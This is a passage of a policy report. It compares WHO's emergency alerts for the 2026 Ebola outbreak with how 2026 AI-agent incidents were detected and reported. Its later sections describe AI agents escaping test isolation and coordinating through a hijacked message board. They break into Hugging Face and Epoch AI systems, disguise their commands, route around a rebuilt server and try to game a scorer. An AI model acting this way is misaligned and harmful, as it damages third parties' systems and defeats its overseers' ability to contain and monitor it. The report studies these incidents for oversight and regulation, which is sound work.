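Tedros declared this emergency far faster than WHO had declared the two earlier Ebola emergencies. The next table shows the number of days to each declaration, counted from WHO's official notification in 2014 and from the government's public announcement in 2018 and 2026.

| Ebola epidemic | Days until the declaration | Cases at the declaration | Total cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
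| West Africa, 2014–2016 | 138 | 1,711 | About 28,600 |
| Kivu, 2018–2020 | 350 | 2,512 | 3,470 |
| Bundibugyo virus, 2026 | 2 | 256, mostly suspected | More than 12,000 so far |

The slowest declaration came in the smallest of the three epidemics, Kivu, where responders had an effective vaccine and a test that worked locally. Responders in 2026 had neither, and declaring quickly could not make up for that. The quick declaration may still have helped, since nobody knows how the present epidemic would have grown without it.

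Some help followed within days. On 20 May WHO announced another $3.4 million from its emergency fund, bringing its total to $3.9 million. Think Global Health reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and the Gates Foundation quickly pledged money and support after the declarations by WHO and Africa CDC. WHO's declaration may not have been the reason, because the US government had responded quickly to most earlier outbreaks, whether or not WHO had declared an emergency. On 25 May Tedros warned that responders were "playing catch-up", and on 28 May Africa CDC said that the pledges had fallen from $500 million to $290 million in a week.

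The declaration had a more direct effect on research. *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 45* (IPPS, 2026) explains that it started the 100-day countdown for the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of such an emergency. The hundredth day was 25 August. Three months later, the committee was still calling for faster trials of candidate vaccines and treatments.

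By mid-November the response was much larger. The country had more than two dozen laboratories that could diagnose the disease, up from two, and close to 2,000 treatment beds, according to a joint statement by international agencies in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). New cases in Bunia had halved, and several early centres of the epidemic were under control. But the country was still finding 400 to 500 cases a week, and two-thirds of confirmed deaths happened outside treatment centres. Late pay for health workers was also slowing the response.

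Uganda did much better with the same virus and the same declaration. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (2026) found that the country detected its outbreak in six days, reported it in less than one and completed its early response in two. Only five of its 20 patients caught the virus in Uganda. The government activated its national task force on 16 May, the day before the declaration, so its success owed more to its own preparation than to the declaration.

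### Border closures against advice

On 17 May WHO advised that "no country should close its borders", arguing that closures push people towards unmonitored crossings, damage local economies and obstruct the response. Four days later Uganda closed its land border with the Democratic Republic of the Congo. WHO used milder language in its formal recommendations of 22 May, writing that it did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers "at the time" it issued them.

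Uganda had found the virus in travellers before the declaration and had good reason to fear more cases, so the declaration may not have prompted the border closure. The closure may have helped Uganda contain its outbreak, but it also made the epidemic in Congo harder to measure. *Estimating true size of the Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), by the Canadian outbreak-tracking company BlueDot, used 14 exported cases to estimate 1,345 cases on the Congolese side by 9 June. Allowing for reduced traffic after the closure doubled the estimate to 2,689. ECDC also noted that airport closures and border controls had disrupted the travel patterns on which another model relied.

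### Late because detection was late

Experts generally supported the decision. Vinod Balasubramaniam, a virologist at Monash University in Malaysia, called it "scientifically justified" in comments that Science Media Centre Spain published. Daniela Manno of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine was more concerned about late detection, because the number of suspected cases suggested to her that the virus had been spreading for several weeks before anyone recognised it.

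The earliest known patient, a health worker in Bunia, fell ill on 24 April, but the Red Cross said that three of its workers who later died had probably caught the virus in late March. The CDC used a model to estimate that the first human infection occurred in mid to late February. When health authorities announced the outbreak, they already had 246 suspected cases. Think Global Health calculates that this was five times as many as when the West African outbreak was announced, and more than at the announcement of any earlier Ebola outbreak.

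There may have been warnings. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) describes four clusters of suspicious illness in the wider region in March and April, including a suspected Ebola case in North Kivu that laboratories never resolved. These may have had nothing to do with Bundibugyo virus. In Burundi, for example, one cluster of 35 patients tested negative for the major viruses of the Ebola family. Such signals are easier to recognise once the outbreak is known.

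Critics disagree about who was responsible for the delay. *The cost of blind spots* (2026) links the late detection to the closure of the US aid agency USAID in 2025, which weakened disease surveillance abroad. Others blame WHO for waiting ten days after the alert to tell the public. Fighting, remote locations and the need to send samples to Kinshasa also caused delay, and nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.

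WHO could at least have warned the public sooner. By 5 May it knew that four health workers had died within days in an area with a lot of travel, and it did not need to identify the virus to warn people about a possibly contagious illness. A declaration at that point would have been harder to justify. The IHR do not require an identified cause, but nobody yet had evidence that the disease had crossed a border or was unusual.

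If the outbreak was doubling every ten days, it doubled between the alert and the announcement, and grew about fivefold between the first known patient's symptoms and the declaration. It would have grown by about 15% in the two days Tedros saved by not waiting for a committee. A local test that detected Bundibugyo virus would probably have saved far more time than the new procedure did.

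## Would graded alerts or clearer criteria help?

WHO has no formal alert below a PHEIC, so the Director-General can only declare one or decline to. In January 2020, several committee members gave this as a reason to wait, because they thought the coronavirus was serious but not yet serious enough for a PHEIC. Reformers have since proposed a milder alert, a stronger one, separate regional alerts, and more transparent decisions.

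### The case for a milder alert

Committee members who expect a declaration to bring border closures and lost trade will want strong evidence before they advise one, even though a yes-or-no alarm allows them to say yes while unsure. A milder alert would let them warn governments earlier and would do less damage if the danger faded.

In 2020 the World Health Assembly asked WHO to study additional alerts, and WHO consulted its members in January 2021. Lothar Wieler, who chaired the outside experts reviewing how the IHR had worked during COVID-19, listed the arguments on both sides in *IHR Review Committee on the Functioning of the IHR* (2021). Supporters said that countries could prepare in stages and donors could give money in proportion to the danger. They also thought governments might report outbreaks sooner if the first alert was less likely to bring travel bans. Phelan and Gostin (2025),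 in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, report that a separate committee that oversees WHO's emergencies programme also recommended a graded PHEIC.

The argument about reporting is the weakest of these, because travel bans often follow the news of an outbreak rather than its official label. Airlines had suspended flights to West Africa before Chan declared the Ebola emergency in 2014, and some governments had restricted travellers from China before Tedros declared the COVID-19 emergency.

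The threshold rule helps show when a milder alert would be worth having. Suppose that missing a serious event is four times as bad as a false alarm. Without a milder alert, the Director-General should then declare once the probability of a serious event reaches 20%. If a mistaken alert does a fifth as much damage as a mistaken declaration, the best choice depends on how much of a declaration's benefit the alert delivers.

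| Share of a declaration's benefit that the alert delivers | Issue the alert if the probability is | Declare a full emergency if it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 9% to 29% | Above 29% |
| 30% | 14% to 22% | Above 22% |
| 10% | Never | Above 20% |

An intermediate alert is useful only if it brings a larger share of a full declaration's benefit than of its harm. If governments mostly ignore it, the Director-General is better off choosing between a full declaration and none.

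### Why the Review Committee rejected it

Opponents of an intermediate alert, according to Wieler's list, pointed out that nobody had said who would issue it or by what criteria. It was also unclear how WHO's actions would differ from its routine Disease Outbreak News notices. An intermediate alert could also mislead governments about an event that was still confined to one region but already needed the world's attention, as the Wuhan outbreak did.

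The committee delivered its findings in April 2021 in WHO's *Report of the Review Committee* (2021). It concluded that extra alert levels would not have solved the problems of 2020, according to *Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), a summary by the World Federation of Public Health Associations (WFPHA). Many governments had responded slowly or inadequately even after WHO declared the PHEIC, and the committee thought that following the existing rules more consistently could have led to faster action.

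That is a strong argument about February 2020, when WHO had already issued its highest alarm and most governments did little, but it is a weaker answer to the members who hesitated in January over whether to issue the alarm. The people who reached this finding also knew the existing system from the inside. The committee's rapporteur, Preben Aavitsland, had chaired the meeting that declined to advise a declaration over Kivu in June 2019.

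Academic critics of "traffic light" schemes, including Clare Wenham and colleagues in *The Lancet* in 2021, raised a different concern, that a divided committee could settle on amber because everyone could accept it, regardless of the evidence. On 23 January 2020 amber would have been the obvious compromise, and WHO would have issued a formal alert a week before the declaration. But the committee might then have felt less pressure to go further on 30 January. An amber option would also have made it easier for the Kivu committee to refuse a full declaration in June 2019.

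The nearest precedent for graded alerts, WHO's old six-phase influenza scale, is not encouraging. In 2009 its top phase triggered vaccine contracts for a virus that Chan herself called moderate.

An intermediate alert would probably have prevented only one past delay, the week between the committee's split over COVID-19 and the declaration. Even then, the gain would have been small, because the committee gave countries much of the same advice on 23 January without a formal alert.

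The Review Committee preferred to improve WHO's ordinary warnings. It wanted WHO to be "more assertive" and open in sharing its rapid risk assessments, according to Devex's *Could a mid alert system work for health emergencies*. WHO could do this through Disease Outbreak News or through a new World Alert and Response Notice (WARN), which would tell countries how to stop an event from becoming a global crisis.

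This proposal addresses failures that occur earlier in an outbreak than those a middle alert level would address. With a notice built around action, WHO could have told hospitals in mid-January 2020 to assume that the coronavirus was spreading between people. In May 2026 it could have warned of the unexplained deaths in Mongbwalu before anyone had identified the virus. Confidentiality rules limit what WHO can publish about information that governments give it, but Wieler suggested that WHO use existing exceptions more assertively. The notice would still depend on WHO being willing to contradict a government, which it was not in January 2020.

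### A level above the alarm

In the 2024 negotiations, member states rejected a lower alert and instead added the pandemic emergency above the PHEIC. Phelan and Gostin write that this brings WHO's alerts into line with what its members expect. The new level attaches legal criteria to a word that people already recognise, and the events of March 2020 help explain its appeal. Governments had largely ignored the PHEIC, but many announced lockdowns soon after Tedros used the word "pandemic".

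The new level cannot improve the first warning, because the Director-General considers it only after finding that there is a PHEIC. If the committee cannot agree that there is a PHEIC, it has no reason to discuss the higher level. Phelan and Gostin also point out that the higher level brings no separate powers or outcomes.

A separate "pandemic emergency" alert might have helped in February 2020. Most of its conditions require only a high risk, so Tedros could plausibly have declared one on 30 January or soon afterwards, weeks before he called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. But if governments reacted in March mainly to the cases around them, as seems likely, the word "pandemic" alone would have prompted fewer of them to act in February.

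The first test came on 17 May 2026, when WHO's announcement gave reasons for each of the three PHEIC conditions but ruled out a pandemic emergency in a single clause, without saying which condition was missing. The committee agreed two days later. On 20 May, Tedros told reporters that the risk was high nationally and regionally but low globally, according to Xinhua's *WHO says Ebola outbreak not "pandemic emergency"* (2026). By then there were 51 confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the number of suspected cases had more than doubled in four days, to almost 600.

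The committee's chair, Lucille Blumberg, came closer to giving a reason when she stressed that people catch Ebola through direct contact with blood and body fluids, not through the air (Johnson, 2026, *Ebola Risk is High Inside DR Congo But It’s No Pandemic Emergency*). A virus that spreads this way is less likely to become established in many countries at once, so the first condition was probably not met. It is less clear whether the others were. Health workers had died, WHO was already advising countries on what to do if their capacities were overwhelmed, and it considered all the neighbouring countries at high risk. Since a high risk can satisfy the definition, WHO should have explained why this one did not.

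Later events support the decision. WHO again ruled out a pandemic emergency after the committee's August meeting. WHO reported that Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July. By mid-November, countries outside the Democratic Republic of the Congo had only about 30 confirmed cases in total. The virus had reached eight Congolese provinces, according to WHO, but it had not spread widely within multiple countries.

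The higher level could also make an ordinary PHEIC sound less urgent. Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* described the PHEIC, which was WHO's highest alarm until recently, as WHO's "second-highest level of alert". Several headlines that week described the outbreak by what it was not. Nobody has shown that this wording reduced the money or staff that countries sent, but it could have given a government that wanted to wait a reason to do so.

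### A regional alarm

Some outbreaks are very dangerous for nearby countries but much less so for the rest of the world. In 2022, when the African Union made its health agency, Africa CDC, autonomous, it gave the agency the power to declare a public health emergency of continental security for such outbreaks, after consulting the affected member states. *From PHEIC to PHECs* (Evaborhene, 2026) describes the criterion for declaring one as a regional threat to public health security across the Union.

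Africa CDC first used this power on 13 August 2024, over mpox. WHO had ended its mpox emergency in May 2023, although the virus was still spreading in Africa. By August, 13 African countries had reported 17,541 cases and 517 deaths. Compared with the same period of 2023, cases had risen by 160% and deaths by 19%, so deaths per 100 cases had fallen from about 6.4 to 2.9. Better detection may explain part of the rise in cases, because mild illness is easier to miss than a death, but the disease may also have been reaching people less likely to die of it.

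Tedros declared a second mpox emergency the next day. Evaborhene says it is unclear whether Africa CDC influenced him. WHO's committee met on 14 August, so Tedros had almost certainly called the meeting before Africa CDC acted.

A regional body differs from WHO mainly in who decides, and African officials are likely to give more weight to a danger confined to Africa than a global committee does. Evaborhene argues instead that a regional body can decide faster because a WHO declaration requires significant spread across borders. However, the IHR require only a risk of such spread, so Tedros could have acted just as early on the same evidence.

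Some practical help followed the declaration. The African Union released $10.4 million, and Africa CDC agreed with the European Union's emergency health authority and the manufacturer Bavarian Nordic to distribute 200,000 vaccine doses. But Africa CDC's own epidemic fund began operating only in February 2025, and vaccine supply still depended on companies and governments outside the continent.

Africa CDC's procedure was no more open than WHO's. Its head, Jean Kaseya, said he had consulted member states, technical experts and regional institutions, and that the decision reflected both scientific evidence and political consensus. Critics objected in 2026 that the agency had not disclosed how it weighted its criteria or how its experts voted. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether evidence or politics determined the decision.

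Of the past failures, Kivu is the one a regional alarm might have prevented. In October 2018 WHO's committee called the regional risk high but advised against a declaration because it did not expect the virus to spread beyond bordering countries. Africa CDC could have declared a continental emergency on those facts if it had held that power at the time. Funding would have been a bigger problem. WHO was $54.4 million short for February to July 2019, and a contribution the size of the one for mpox would have covered about a fifth of the gap.

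A regional alarm is less promising where the affected governments oppose it, as WHO officials feared they would in West Africa in 2014. Africa CDC has to consult those governments, which are members of the African Union, the body that oversees it. Africa CDC also declared an emergency over Ebola in 2026, but a regional agency cannot declare an emergency over a virus that no local laboratory has detected.

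### Votes, dissents and reasons

The criteria could be made clearer without requiring a fixed number of cases, which would usually be reached too late. A simpler reform would require the committee and the Director-General to publish a finding on each of the three legal conditions, with reasons, and to report separately what they expect a declaration to achieve. Hemmat and colleagues found that committees gave longer explanations after 2020, but still not consistently. Phelan and Gostin conclude that the 2024 amendments do not substantively change how the committees are governed.

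Written findings would probably have made the Kivu refusal of June 2019 much harder to defend. The committee would have had to write that the event was extraordinary and threatened other states, but failed the third condition because formal recommendations would not improve the response. WHO's lawyers could then have pointed out that the treaty contains no such test. In January 2020, written findings might have exposed the demand for local transmission abroad, and a published vote would have made it clear that half the committee could not block a declaration, because the decision was Tedros's.

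Publishing votes may make it hard for some members to support a declaration that their government opposes. Many experts work for governments or depend on them for funding, and at least one member should be a nominee of an affected state. But WHO's secrecy about its swine flu advisers probably damaged its reputation more than disclosing their modest industry ties would have.

Evidence on candour comes from central banking. In 1993 members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that full transcripts of their meetings would be published after a delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members then became less willing to voice disagreement. The Federal Reserve already published members' votes, so the finding is stronger evidence against releasing transcripts than against releasing votes. A health committee also differs from a permanent one because its members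 serve for a single event and have less of a career to protect on the committee.

WHO's handling of mpox in July 2022 offers a reasonable middle course between secrecy and full disclosure. Tedros said how many committee members were for and against declaring an emergency, and WHO published both sides' arguments without naming who made them. Readers could judge the reasoning, and no government could easily punish a particular member. Disclosing a close count may weaken a declaration, but in January 2020 the chair of the COVID-19 committee told reporters about its even split anyway.

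Publishing the committee's votes would not have shortened the delay over West Africa, because Chan did not convene a committee until August 2014. To cover such cases, WHO would also have to explain why it had not called a meeting. It could do so within a fixed time after a state notifies it of an outbreak that has crossed a border.

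## Which parts of the health model hold for a fast-spreading AI harm?

WHO's procedures suit a danger that spreads from person to person, grows faster than the official count and first appears in a country whose government holds most of the evidence. Harm from AI systems may not follow that pattern. In 2026 several companies found that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser) had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents did far less damage than an epidemic, but investigators have dated them precisely enough to show who knew what and when.

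### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards so that the test, called ExploitGym, would measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

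The first signs came almost three months earlier. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates them to 20 April, when an agent left a file on an internal server that supplied software to agents. On 12 May an agent used the server to ask others for a missing file, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet, and around then an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

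On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. A second alert on 5 July led them to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI rebuilt the server with tighter restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

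They first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of 11 July. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, then announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack and that the company had reported it to the police but did not know whose model was responsible.

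OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert that seemed unrelated led OpenAI to investigate its own network. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI told the public the following day.

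The number of agents involved emerged only on 26 August, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

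The explanation for the attack also changed. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, according to its reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

### Longer delays elsewhere

On 18 June an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. The organisations OpenAI had notified about its agents by late September included four Australian government bodies, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*.

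Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Mousicos (2026) reported the disclosure the next day in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*.

Another incident followed in October, when Trajectory Labs, a research company, was studying how agents behave when their task is impossible. It told them to get the answers to non-existent problems from a mathematics test owned by Epoch AI, a research organisation, and never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' passwords and private records. Epoch logged more than 36,000 requests in three hours to a test address it had set up, according to the Russian-language site AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. The press reported the incident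 on 16 November.

| From | To | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent message on OpenAI's server, 12 May | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, 20 July | 69 |
| First monitoring alert, 27 June | Attack on Hugging Face begins, 11 July | 14 |
| Attack begins, 11 July | Hugging Face discloses it, 16 July | 5 |
| Attack begins, 11 July | OpenAI links its agents to it, 20 July | 9 |
| Attack begins, 11 July | METR publishes the number of agents, 26 August | 46 |
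| Medicare portal access, 18 June | OpenAI tells the Australian government, 10 September | 84 |
| Earliest Anthropic breach, April | Anthropic discloses the breaches, 30 July | 91 to 120 |
| Agents probe Epoch's website, 20 October | Press reports, 16 November | 27 |

By comparison, the 2026 Ebola outbreak occurred in a region with fighting and no suitable local test, and it was announced 21 days after the first known patient's symptoms began. Most of the AI incidents took longer to become public, even though they took place on computers that record much of what happens on them. The delay was shortest in the incident that the victim itself detected.

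### Contagion or a common source?

The message board worked a little like an infection. Agents that found it read what others had learned, took on tasks from them and often joined their projects. But it could only draw in agents that OpenAI had already started. Hugging Face's servers ran the agents' commands without becoming agents, so the attack did not spread from victim to victim as a virus does.

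Similar incidents at different companies look more like what epidemiologists call a common-source outbreak, in which people in many places fall ill without infecting one another, for example by eating food from one contaminated batch. Anthropic and Meta have said that their systems broke into places they should not have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026), published in August, describes unauthorised actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents during security tests.

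Impossible tasks may be part of the common source. METR reports that about 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and that agents assigned those targets searched widely for ways to cheat. The agent that wrote the first message in May also had a task it could not complete, and Trajectory Labs deliberately set an impossible task.

But the incidents had different causes. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* points out that some models broke through their isolation, while others had an open route to the internet because of a configuration error and had been told they were in a simulation. A government that treated all the incidents as one outbreak might fix the wrong fault.

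### Growth without a steady doubling time

Cases of a new disease often double at a fairly steady rate for several weeks, because the rate depends on how the disease passes between people. But the number of agents on the message board depended heavily on OpenAI's schedule. More than 50 joined within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, and many more arrived when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July.

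If "a few hours" means six, the number doubled about once an hour at first. It then took up to five days to rise from 50 to 1,200, doubling about once a day. The doubling time therefore lengthened more than twentyfold in less than a week. The published doubling times for COVID-19 in January 2020 differed only by a factor of about three.

Damage can also grow much faster than the number of agents. The agents went from one Hugging Face server to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Even a regulator that received a report within 24 hours of the first intrusion would have learned of it after the agents had gained most of that access.

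### What counts as a case?

A confirmed case of Ebola can be defined as a person with a positive laboratory test, but AI incidents have no such definition. The July attack could count as one case, as 700 if each agent is a case, or as roughly 17,600 if each action that Hugging Face recovered from its records is a case.

The totals for OpenAI are equally hard to compare. On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that it had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* gives the number of these incidents covered by public reports as 27, while Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) gives it as 28. No court has tested the allegations, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack.

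OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). One loss of control can affect several organisations or none, so the number notified can't be used to check the figure of 80.

According to California's figures, the public knew of about a third of the incidents. The authorities in Wuhan detected a much smaller share of infections in January 2020, an estimated 5% to 9%. But the Wuhan estimates were meant to include infections that nobody had found, while the figure of 80 includes only what OpenAI had found and reported to the state.

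The worst cases tend to come to light first, as they did with swine flu. OpenAI found many of the milder incidents only when it searched its records after July, and NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe incident OpenAI had identified. As the search widens, the number of known incidents rises and their average severity probably falls.

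Epidemiologists sometimes estimate a hidden total by comparing two independent lists. Suppose a company disclosed 28 incidents, and outside researchers found 10, of which 4 were on the company's list. The company's list would seem to cover about 40% of all incidents, which implies a total of 70. Lists of AI incidents are rarely independent, because victims often learn of an incident from the developer. That would increase the overlap and make the estimated total too low.

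The distinction between suspected and confirmed cases would still be useful. On 16 July the break-in at Hugging Face was confirmed, but the AI system suspected of it had not been identified. The two companies' records matched on 20 July, which provided the kind of confirmation a laboratory test gives for a disease. Epoch has not had such confirmation, because it could not independently verify Trajectory Labs' statement that its agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon model.

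In November, computer failures hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that an unnamed contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible, although Mullin was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, investigators traced three of the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. An agreed case definition would have prevented anyone from counting these failures as suspected AI incidents without some evidence that an agent was involved.

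### Who holds the evidence?

Outsiders depend on AI developers for evidence, as WHO depended on a secretive Chinese government in January 2020. California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI told NPR, the US public broadcaster, that it had engaged constructively with the state and that every major AI laboratory had found the same problem.

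In July, however, the delay came more from ignorance than from secrecy. Unlike the Chinese authorities, OpenAI did not yet know the central fact, that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several warnings. Better access for regulators would not have helped much if OpenAI's own staff had continued to misread the alerts.

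METR's investigation shows both the value and the limits of voluntary access. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators spent six days on its premises. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of individual agents' work, then a broader set of 1,196 after they pointed out gaps. METR praised the company's openness and said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted.

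METR also acknowledged that, while drafting its report, it had considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. WHO staff similarly worried about losing access to China. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for a narrow first inquiry to establish basic facts quickly, followed by a full one that could take weeks or months.

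A company still has less control over the evidence than a state. California can sue and issue subpoenas, which WHO cannot do. Victims also have their own records, much as Thailand had its own evidence about the coronavirus. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack before the source of the attack knew about it. When a customer runs the agents, as Trajectory Labs did, the evidence is divided among the customer, the victim and possibly the developer.

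### Records that may show the full extent later

AI agents often leave a detailed record of what they did, while most mild infections leave only antibodies in the blood. METR estimated that it could account for a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July, far more than anyone will know about infections in Wuhan.

A complete record can still take months to read. OpenAI is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for other incidents. METR had so much material that it relied on AI agents to analyse it, and warned that the agents made mistakes and might have described the attackers too charitably. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

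The agents also tampered with the evidence, which a virus does not do, though patients may hide symptoms. About 7% of the records METR examined contained tool commands that agents had deliberately disguised, apparently as small experiments. METR found no sign that any agent had deleted or rewritten its history, but could not rule it out.

### Switching off the source

A company can shut down an AI model it runs, which no government can do with Ebola, but the shutdown can take days. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, had shut down nearly all work with the main model's family by 23 July, and stopped training and running the main model two days later. It did not find and shut down one remaining version until 29 July.

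The ability to stop an agent is useful only if somebody decides to use it. On 27 June, staff saw enough to connect the suspicious activity to a test, but they let the test continue. If missing a serious escape is 20 times as bad as a needless pause, then under the threshold rule they should have stopped the test if the probability of a serious escape was above about 5%. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

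Even after OpenAI tightened its security, it took time to stop an agent. California alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened.

No company can switch off an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run it. Hugging Face did not know on 16 July whether its attacker was using such a model, so an authority responding that day could not have known whether a company could switch it off. Switching off a model that hospitals and banks use every day would also be far more disruptive than stopping an internal test.

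In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This is only one executive's forecast, but agents that could keep themselves running on other people's machines would resemble an infectious disease much more closely than the July agents did.

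### A cause that looks for ways around the response

Viruses usually take months to adapt through mutation and selection, but the agents in July adapted within days. OpenAI brought its rebuilt server online early on 6 July, and less than 48 hours later agents had found a new way through it to the internet. They set up another message board the same day. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

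The Epoch incident followed a similar course. When researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the website, some agents noticed the switch and returned to the real one. After the researchers blocked direct access, the agents tried other routes.

Public warnings can be riskier in an AI emergency than in a disease outbreak. WHO can tell everyone how a disease spreads because a virus can't use the information, but an AI agent with internet access might read a warning about a software flaw and exploit the flaw before the owners of vulnerable systems have fixed it.

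### Reporting deadlines

Three laws require AI developers to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets fixed deadlines. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

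| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | When the clock starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IHR | WHO | 24 hours | When the state finishes its assessment, which may take 48 hours |
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 to 15 days for other harms | When the developer learns that its model was involved |
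| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | When the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |

SB 53 also requires a developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

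The date a deadline starts from matters more than its length. The next table applies each rule's deadline to three dates on which OpenAI learned something important, assuming the rule was in force and covered the event.

| If the clock had started on | Three days (IHR or RAISE Act) | Five days (EU code) | Fifteen days (SB 53) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June, first monitoring alert | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
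| 5 July, agents' control of the server discovered | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July, link to Hugging Face found | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

OpenAI's public statement on 21 July came before every deadline if the reporting period is counted from 20 July. If it is counted from either earlier date, a regulator with a three-day or five-day rule would have received a report before the attack began.

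The laws probably did not cover those earlier events. SB 53 applies mainly when someone is hurt or when a catastrophic risk causes harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Even the July attack may not have qualified. The EU Act likewise defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, and it may not cover an internal research model that never goes on sale.

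Under the IHR, states should report much earlier, even before anyone knows the cause. A comparable rule for AI would have covered a group of agents that had taken over a server and were communicating without permission. It would also produce many more reports of harmless oddities, so the receiving office would need enough technical staff to sort them.

The reports also go to authorities with narrower duties than those of WHO, which can use a notification to warn other countries. The authorities in the EU, California and New York don't have to warn every other government, and none of the three laws required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare portal.

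### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

| Feature | Disease outbreak | AI incidents of 2026 | Does the health model hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What spreads | A pathogen | Methods shared between agents, and similar faults at several companies | Partly |
| Speed | Often a fairly steady doubling time at first | Depends on how many agents an operator starts, and can change within hours | No |
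| Counting | Known cases lag behind infections | Known incidents lag behind actual ones | Yes |
| Case definition | Usually agreed early, then revised | None agreed | No |
| Who holds the evidence | Mainly the affected state | Developers, their customers and victims | Partly |
| Switching off the source | Impossible | Possible if a known operator controls the model | No |
| Adaptation | Mutation over months | Deliberate workarounds within days | No |
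| Later record | Incomplete | Potentially almost complete | No |

The health model is most useful for judging the first reports. A low count of AI incidents is weak evidence of safety, especially when it comes from a company with an interest in keeping it low. An authority can therefore treat gaps in the count as a sign of danger, as WHO did when it declared the Ebola emergency in May 2026.

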